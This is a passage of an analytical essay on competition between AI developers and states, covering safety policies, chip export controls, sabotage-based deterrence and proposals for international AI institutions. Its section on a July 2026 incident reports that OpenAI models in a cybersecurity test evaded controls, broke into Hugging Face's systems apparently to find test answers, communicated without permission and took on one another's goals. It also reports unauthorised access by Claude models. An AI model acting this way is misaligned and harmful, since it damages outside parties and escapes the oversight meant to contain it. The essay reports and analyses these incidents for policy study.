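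OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism at the time. The Decoder noted that any such adjustment must not raise the overall level of risk.

That condition is weaker than it sounds. If a rival's model already gives criminals most of the help that OpenAI's would, releasing OpenAI's model with looser safeguards adds little to the danger, so the change could meet the condition. A third company could then reason the same way, and so could a fourth. Each change would add little danger, but all four companies would end up with the safeguards of the least careful one. The clause isn't limited to American rivals, so a release in China could start the process.

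Anthropic (2026) attributed its change partly to competition, but also to tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and to a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, RAND had judged in a report that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible", so even a company with no competitors could not have met that standard.

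Anthropic told Business Insider more bluntly that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But companies have a motive to blame their rivals. A firm close to a threshold that might force it to stop developing its best product has a commercial reason to remove the threshold, whether or not a rival is about to overtake it.

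The new policy also left existing safeguards in place. Anthropic had introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve them. The policy added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, but dropped a promise about future models.

Competition can also spread good practice. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built comparable filters against bioweapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It seems to work when a safeguard is easy enough to copy and improves a company's reputation, but it has not yet led several companies to commit to stopping at the same point.

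### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. Modal, a cloud company that early reports counted as a second victim, told Fortune (2026) that its platform was not breached and that the models had used a program one of its customers had left open to anyone on the internet.

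OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several causes. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. They found ways to communicate without permission and took on goals from one another. The test also lacked protections that OpenAI used in its public products, including automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning. Warning signs that staff saw in late May did not reach the people who needed to know.

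Competition is not on this list, but that is only weak evidence that it played no part, since accident reports usually cover what failed and not why the company was in a hurry. A company under less pressure would plausibly have extended its monitoring to internal tests and stopped to investigate the first warnings, but organisations with no competitors also miss warnings. Chen reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Similar failures at two rivals could come from the same pressure to move fast, or from the difficulty of containing very capable models.

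OpenAI's response is evidence against the strongest version of the fourth premise. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to safety work and still had its largest planned training run on hold at the end of August, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". So a leading company slowed part of its work without a treaty, a law or a promise from any rival. But it did so after an accident that had reached its own research systems, and it was preparing its next model, Astra, at the same time.

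The incident supports the claim that missing global rules are the cause more clearly than the claim that competition has lowered safety. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test but still had to deal with the break-in. The models could have taken the same route across a national border.

### Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

American officials have often said that they oppose AI regulation because of China, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects many examples. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he argued that America should beat China through innovation, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would lose the race without it. Google also asked the federal government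 to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI argued that such laws could weaken national security.

The argument has support in both parties, although Democrats more often add that well-designed rules could help America lead. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In September 2026, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules. According to Reuters, as relayed by Chen, he answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Both men accepted a need for "guardrails".

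Fear of China may not be the main reason politicians don't regulate AI, even when they say it is. Someone who dismisses the dangers, as Trump does, has little reason to regulate even if China does. A president worried about a market crash would also hesitate to slow the industry, even if China had no AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

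China has also relaxed planned AI rules, though on a smaller scale. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to obtain licences in advance. The final version dropped that requirement, and Reuters judged it "far less onerous" than the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China regulates leniently to give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. The evidence on motive is weaker than in the American case because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

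### Whether giving up safety rules buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to win first and deal with safety afterwards. He argues that the policy makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
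- Getting to the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri's main evidence against the first assumption is how quickly Chinese models caught up, even though the United States had $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and China had $9.3 billion.

Abiri draws mostly on other industries to argue against the second assumption. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The American drug regulator's median review time for new medicines fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Abiri admits that bad rules exist, and cites American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

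The financial and medical examples compare a slow regulator with a faster one. They show that governments can reduce the delay, but not that a regulated company moves as fast as an unregulated one. The environmental studies are more relevant, though a carmaker has years to redesign an engine, while an AI company may be only a few months ahead of its rival.

Abiri's own account of China includes a case that is harder to reconcile with his argument. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while completing a security assessment. A similar delay in the United States would use up nearly all of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured. Short leads therefore make the second assumption more plausible, even though they undermine the first. But other Chinese models passed within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit, which suggests that much of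 Baidu's delay came from applying early.

The third assumption matters most. Abiri argues that a developer working without safeguards creates dangerous capabilities sooner, and that these capabilities soon spread to everyone else. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then AI that helps groups with modest resources develop biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls. A government that speeds up this process gains a few months' advantage but creates lasting dangers.

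American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company releases a model that helps people make weapons, Americans face that danger however strict their own laws are. This objection weakens Abiri's argument for rules on what American models may do, but it hardly affects the case for requiring companies to protect their models from theft. Those requirements improve safety and also help American companies stay ahead, because a rival could take the lead by stealing a model.

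His argument refutes the claim that any safety rule would make a country lose the race, but it does not show that a long pause would set a country back only a little. It also weakens the case for global rules. If good regulation barely sets a country back and makes it safer, each government would gain by adopting it alone. Governments that failed to do so would be misjudging their own interests, and correcting that would not require a treaty.

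### What experts expect and what players do

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody takes extra precautions, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

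One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race each other and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No extra precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
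| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |

The risk from racing falls by more than half, and the other two by a little over two-fifths. The participants apparently thought that moderate measures could considerably reduce the risk from racing. But they weren't told whether those measures included an international agreement, and they probably imagined different policies.

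There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. When all participants picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The study is good evidence that many specialists regard racing as dangerous, but it did not measure whether any company had become less careful.

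*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI grows more powerful. Races tended to destabilise the game's world. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a session.

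These findings rest on the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, and no comparison group played without a race. The designers also decided how dangerous haste would be, so a disaster in the game partly reflects what they already believed. Players, like the volunteers in the race experiment, face no real losses. The games are better evidence of how an agreement might break down than of how likely a disaster is. Still, it is somewhat encouraging that players who had been given a race to win so often tried to negotiate.

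### Rules passed during the race

Racing has not made safety rules impossible, since three American states have passed them. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

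Companies have adapted to these laws while continuing to compete. OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how its practices meet California and European Union requirements, Anthropic has its own compliance framework, and both companies have stayed in the market.

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and set no common limit on what a developer may build or how fast. California's law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Mandatory disclosure is still useful. Platformer points out that OpenAI published more detail about the July incident than it was required to, so the public's knowledge of it depended largely on the company's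 goodwill.

Even the state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws think those laws are not enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the frontier laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace state, federal or international measures.

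China's rules go further in one respect, because regulators check a product before the public can use it. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. Companies must submit security assessments and respect "core socialist values". These rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, which it would want even without a race. They also apply only to products offered to the public, so a company can develop a far more capable model internally without triggering them. China's record shows that a government will accept some delay for a purpose it cares about, but it is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would slow frontier development to reduce a danger it shares with Washington.

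Markets also provide some protection. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that deletes its records, and an insurer that has to pay for such accidents can charge careless customers more. This gives developers a reason to make products reliable even when the law does not. The incentive is weakest for the dangers discussed here. Customers gain little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack someone else. Insurers need past claims to set prices, and they cap payouts, so the losses from a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer would fall mostly on other people. The July incident happened inside a company during a test, where no customer could have noticed the missing safeguards.

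### How much the missing global rules explain

The lack of effective global rules for frontier AI cannot by itself explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone if necessary. There were no such rules when Anthropic made the promise in September 2023, and there were still none when it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In the meantime, models had become more capable, competition had increased and Washington had turned against regulation.

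Missing rules still played a part. Anthropic has written that it expected the safeguards for its most dangerous future models to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped to coordinate with governments worldwide by the time it needed them. Its promise therefore depended partly on rules that governments never adopted. But American rules would have met much of that need, and Anthropic specifically mentions the federal government's slow progress.

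The pressure from the race between companies also comes from a lack of American rules rather than global ones. Congress could require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to monitor internal tests or to delay any model that fails an audit, and none of them would lose ground to the other two. It could also apply the law to Chinese companies that sell in the United States, just as the European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU.

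The absence of global rules would still be an indirect cause if fear of China kept Congress from acting. That fear probably does deter some members. But the states have passed laws without any assurance from China, and a treaty would not change Trump's disbelief in the dangers. An agreement with China would remove only one of the arguments against federal regulation.

How far a federal law could go on its own depends on the American lead. If a law slowed American developers by a fixed percentage while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would last for its current length divided by the slowdown. A three-month lead would last 15 months under a 20% slowdown (3 ÷ 0.2). The two rows below use rounded versions of the gaps that Raschka and Epoch AI measured.

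| American lead today | 10% slower | 20% slower | 50% slower | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months | 15 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 70 months | 35 months | 14 months | 7 months |

These figures are rough. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies probably would too, and the lead would last longer than the table shows. If AI began to speed up AI research, each month of the lead would matter more, and any government would be more reluctant to give it up. Even without that, few governments would be willing to use up the whole lead.

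A safeguard that takes a fixed amount of time sets a developer back much less than slower development does. If auditors need a month to examine each model and the developer keeps working on the next one meanwhile, every release comes a month later than it would have, but the developer's lead shrinks by only one month in total. Monitoring may cause even less delay. OpenAI found that its current monitoring, had it been running on the July test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. A law requiring such monitoring would take some computing power and staff time, but it would not give China the lead.

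So domestic law could remove most of the pressure to skimp on ordinary precautions such as audits, monitoring and incident reports, but it could do much less about the pressure against a long slowdown. Once a pause lasts longer than America's lead over China, an American government that fears Chinese AI will want to know that China has stopped too, and Congress can't guarantee that by passing a law.

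Congress also cannot make Chinese developers careful. A model that escapes control in Shanghai could break into American companies, just as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The US government can make American networks harder to attack, but only the Chinese government, acting alone or under an agreement, can reduce the chance of such an escape.

An agreement could also make safety cheaper. Anthropic recommends that the most capable models have security that could withstand the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, who today include well-resourced states. It adds that companies and states inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. If China and the United States both belonged to an effective regime, each laboratory could prepare for weaker attackers.

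## Winning or deterring as substitutes for global rules

Some people accept that the leading powers are in a dangerous race but reject global rules as the way out. They doubt that a treaty could make China comply, or fear that it would make the United States give up a lead it could put to good use. Many of them want the United States to get so far ahead that it no longer has to race. Others want each power to threaten to disable any project that might let a rival dominate it.

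### Order from a single leading state

Hegemonic stability theory holds that one dominant state can supply the order that an international authority would otherwise have to provide. It grew out of the economist Charles Kindleberger's 1973 study of the Great Depression. He argued that the slump became so deep partly because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was able to but unwilling.

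The theory treats a stable economic order as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose the order costs 10 to maintain. If ten equal countries each gain 3 from it, they gain 30 together, but none will pay 10 alone to get 3. A country large enough to gain 12 will pay even if nobody helps. *The Fight for Wealth and Power* calls this surplus the hegemon's "net positive return". The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on power. In his *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the dominant state sets and enforces the rules, and the order is in danger once a challenger catches up.

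*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* objects that the theory overlooks that countries can cooperate to supply the same goods themselves. Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that a small group of large states could do this. In the example, two countries that each gain 6 would not pay 10 alone, but they could split the cost equally and each come out 1 ahead. Frontier AI has only two leading powers, so it is the kind of case he had in mind, although two rivals also worry more about relative gains than a larger group would.

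### The case for American dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that democratic allies need a "healthy lead" to have any margin for error when superintelligence arrives, and that only American leadership can realistically produce a regime to stop dangerous AI from spreading. In his view, the leader would make the world safer by removing the need to race, then enforce the rules that nobody can enforce now.

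Winning the race can substitute for global rules only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. That is plausible if AI sharply accelerates AI research, but at the present pace the winner's advantage looks much smaller. According to an article in Lawfare, AI capabilities are likely to spread even faster than advanced weapons did in the past.

The United States would also have to lengthen its lead, now a few months, and protect it. Its companies' security would not stop a determined state from stealing a model. Aschenbrenner proposed that the government take over the leading laboratories, which has not happened. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected, though Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better.

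Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader with a bigger advantage can take more precautions before the follower overtakes it. But a leader that can slow down may not want to, and Trump has responded to talk of a slowdown by saying he wants to stay ahead of China. Likewise, in Kindleberger's own history, the United States of the 1930s had the means to steady the world economy and didn't use them.

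Finally, other countries have to accept the leader's rules or be too weak to refuse them. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, after the two rivals negotiated it together. A country with superintelligence might be much harder to refuse than the United States was in 1946, but the outcome would then depend on how that country chose to use its power.

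### Governance as a Chinese strategy

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, give a more immediate reason to be wary of global rules. They argue that the country that sets AI standards gains an advantage in world markets, and that China is trying to set them. China has proposed a new international initiative or action plan in each of the last few years, and it appeals to developing countries with talk of inclusiveness and development. If other governments adopt its approach, Chinese companies will export their models more easily, and American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

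Chinese standards also reflect the Communist Party's priorities. Wong and Fedasiuk cite a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical issues. An American company required to meet such a standard abroad might have to choose between censoring its product and losing the market.

This is a good argument against letting China write the rules alone, but a much weaker one against having rules, and Wong and Fedasiuk don't use it to oppose them. They want Washington to join and shape multilateral talks, and they allow that China's engagement may be mostly for show. They are also mostly concerned with standards for content and products. A limit on how powerful a model either country may build would raise different questions, because it would also bind Chinese developers.

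### How chip controls work and what they have achieved

Export controls are Washington's main tool for keeping its lead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets technical limits, and anyone selling China a chip that exceeds them needs a licence, which the bureau can refuse. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan. Other controls cover chipmaking machines.

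The limits have moved in both directions since they began. These are some of the main changes before 2026:

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that both calculate fast and exchange data fast with other chips | Nvidia sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange test | Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20 |
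| January 2025 | Issued a rule to license advanced chips across most of the world | The Trump administration withdrew it in May |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | In August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 | The government was to take 25% of the revenue |

The early changes show how a precise limit leads companies to design products that fall just under it. Nvidia modified its chips to satisfy the 2022 rule, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

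In November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again. Until then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule meant to stop this. It targets companies headquartered in the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must now find out who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

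The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass them on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence. The department skipped the usual public comment period, and the rule took effect on November 19, three days after its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

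Enforcement is the harder part. Johnson cites reports that the company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's AI chips, some of which may have ended up in China. EconoTimes reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the case.

Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless, and China's own chips have not filled the gap so far. Epoch AI's figures imply that even with those chips, China has added only about a seventh as much compute as the United States since 2022.

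OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year. At that pace, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute is roughly 17 months behind, or closer to 13 if that ratio leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a third of China's total. Yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only three to seven months. Chinese developers seem to make up much of the difference by using chips efficiently, renting them abroad and learning from American models. The controls have therefore probably slowed them by less than the hardware gap suggests, though nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without them.

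These months could improve safety, because a government that isn't afraid of soon losing its lead is freer to make its companies run more tests. Roussel and colleagues' model also gives the controls some support. In the model, two unequal states reach mutual restraint at a lower level of perceived harm from a disaster than two equal states do. But no federal law requires American developers to use the extra time for safety, and officials mostly describe the lead as something to keep.

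U.S. chip controls give China more reason to race, at least in chipmaking. They guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market that Nvidia would otherwise dominate, and they strengthen Beijing's suspicion that the United States talks about safety to lock in an advantage. On present evidence, the controls give the United States time it could use for safety, but it has mostly used that time to stay ahead. They would do more for safety if Washington also slowed its own developers, or offered China chips in exchange for joining an agreement.

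### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different way to stop a bid for dominance. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If China thought an American project was about to produce superintelligence, it would sabotage the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. Each side would expect this and hold back.

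The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back. But MAIM depends on attacking before a rival finishes its AI project, rather than retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The case for deterrence begins with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls. Either result would threaten other states, and no assurance of peaceful intent would satisfy them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals can act on this fear, because frontier projects have weak security, rely on fragile supply chains and need huge, hot data centres that are difficult to hide underground.

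To keep such threats from causing a war, each power must be able to see roughly what the other is doing. The two also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack, with an intelligence recursion as the main candidate. They need an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so that the side under pressure has chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja would also discourage states from making their projects too hard to attack.

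### Whether the threat would work

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checks the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence and finds most of them in doubt. One condition is that the threatened cost must outweigh the prize. Suppose a state would gain *G* from reaching superintelligence first, and would lose *K* if saboteurs stopped it, compared with never having tried. If *q* is the chance that sabotage works, the threat deters the state only when

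*q* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *K*)

| Gain from winning | Extra loss if sabotaged | Sabotage must work more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 83% of the time |
| 100 | 2 | 98% of the time |
| 100 | 100 | 50% of the time |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a threat limited to the AI project itself may be too weak. As the prize grows, sabotage has to be closer to certain to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, go further, arguing that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If so, *K* is close to zero, and a state loses almost nothing by trying.

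Sabotage is unlikely to be close to certain to succeed. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer can resume from a saved copy of its model, or switch off the power before a worm spreads. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both continued at a slower pace. A state could strengthen the threat by targeting things other than AI, which raises *K* as in the last row of the table, but that would also make a wider war more likely.

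Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but slowing a race and learning about an opponent fall short of assuring that the opponent's AI projects fail.

The threshold is also hard to define. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Abecassis adds that an intelligence recursion might finish within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say a recursion would take months to years, and that a deterrent can be vague. The United States has never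 said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested that threshold.

The comparison is only partly reassuring because a country knows when it has attacked another's power grid, while a company that uses AI for a growing share of its research may not know when it has crossed a line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents. If so, the United States and China are approaching the line without having agreed where it is.

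Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections, but MIRI objects that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need the inspections first. Security also has to fall within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a project must be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for a rival state to watch it and sabotage it. Every company that tries to protect its models from foreign spies makes this balance harder to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

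It is uncertain whether either government would carry out such a strike. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, so Wildeford and Delaney suspect that China would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

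Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that frightened states would lash out anyway, and that agreed steps would make them less likely to do so by mistake. Their argument holds if governments are already frightened. But if most officials don't yet take superintelligence seriously, announcing the doctrine might lead them to see a rival's data centre as a target. Even its supporters regard MAIM as temporary, a way to hold off a crisis for some years until states can build something easier to verify.

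Some critics would rather reduce the incentive to attack and the harm from losing the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In terms of RAND's race model, a country that could withstand a rival's success would lose less by coming second and so have less reason to race. It could also start building this resilience without waiting for a treaty.

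### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing using the same assumptions that usually support it, namely that AI would provide a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put survival first.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, an American project to build it would threaten China's survival, and China would have reason to attack before the project was finished. It might choose a limited strike and hope to contain the war. Better secrecy might stop China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but China would then have more reason to attack.

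Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to fear a race with China. The United States might hide the project, but its buildings, energy use and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

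A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. That AI would have to improve extremely fast to overpower every other military and AI system, because slower progress would give rivals time to copy it or intervene. This speed would leave researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Success would also give the few people in charge of the system enormous power at home, which they might use to stage a coup, so an American victory intended to protect the country's democracy could end it.

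The argument works well against someone who holds the assumptions and considers racing safe. It is less clear that it shows rivals can stop, even in Katzke and Futerman's own example. In that example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A state that cares only about survival would build, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

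But the United States would do better to hold back if building also carried more than about an 11% risk of a war as bad as losing control. The case for restraint in this example therefore depends on the likelihood of a Chinese attack, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. MAIM depends on it too, because a threat that China would never carry out neither deters the United States nor makes racing more dangerous.

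Katzke and Futerman also say that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both states have so much to gain from mutual restraint. Two entries in their payoff table seem to be reversed, since the table rewards a state for holding back alone, contrary to the text. With the entries switched, a state needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back. The gap between 11% and 90% comes entirely from the numbers they chose, so neither figure shows how good inspections would have to be.

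The argument is weakest where it assumes that both states understand the stakes and want only to survive. Washington appears to believe in AI hegemony more firmly than Beijing does. An American government that wanted dominance for its own sake would have a reason to race even if China were not racing. A China that didn't take superintelligence seriously would be unlikely to attack, so the United States would probably escape the first danger, but not the risk of losing control or the threat to its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman set this case aside because supporters of racing usually say they are acting in self-defence. But Katzke and Futerman also quote Amodei's 2024 hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which goes beyond defence.

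Their proposed remedy also has a practical problem. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, so that states could ban it and keep everything else. At present, the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they develop both with the same staff and chips. A ban on a separate, Manhattan-style project would not affect these companies, even if their next commercial model turned out to be the dangerous one.

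## Treaties and international agencies for AI

The fifth premise of the argument is that governments could design and agree on institutions that make racing less attractive. Most proposals for global institutions are modeled on an existing body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. The proposed institutions would do different jobs, and each would address a different cause of the race.

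Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the early proposals into four models: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a laboratory for safety research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites another 2023 survey, by Maas and Villalobos, that identified seven models. Later proposals tend to go further. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds a rule on which countries may buy advanced chips, and several drafts would cap or ban the most ambitious AI development.

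| Design | Usual model | How it would weaken the race | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel | Persuades governments that they share a danger | Show what a rival is doing |
| Inspecting agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Gives each side evidence that the other is holding back | Punish a breach |
| Certification of countries | Civil aviation rules | Makes careless countries lose trade | Bind a country that others can't afford to cut off |
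| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Speeds up safety research, or gives rivals a share in the same prize | Stop outsiders from building their own AI |
| Cap or ban | Arms control treaties | Forbids the work that rivals are racing to finish | Work without inspections |

Partnerships to spread access to AI matter here mainly as a reward for joining one of the others.

### Shared facts and a duty to report

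In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma once both believe that losing control of AI would be sufficiently worse than losing the race. A trusted scientific panel could persuade their leaders of this without a treaty. It would have to persuade both governments, because one that remained unconvinced would keep racing and give the other a reason to do the same.

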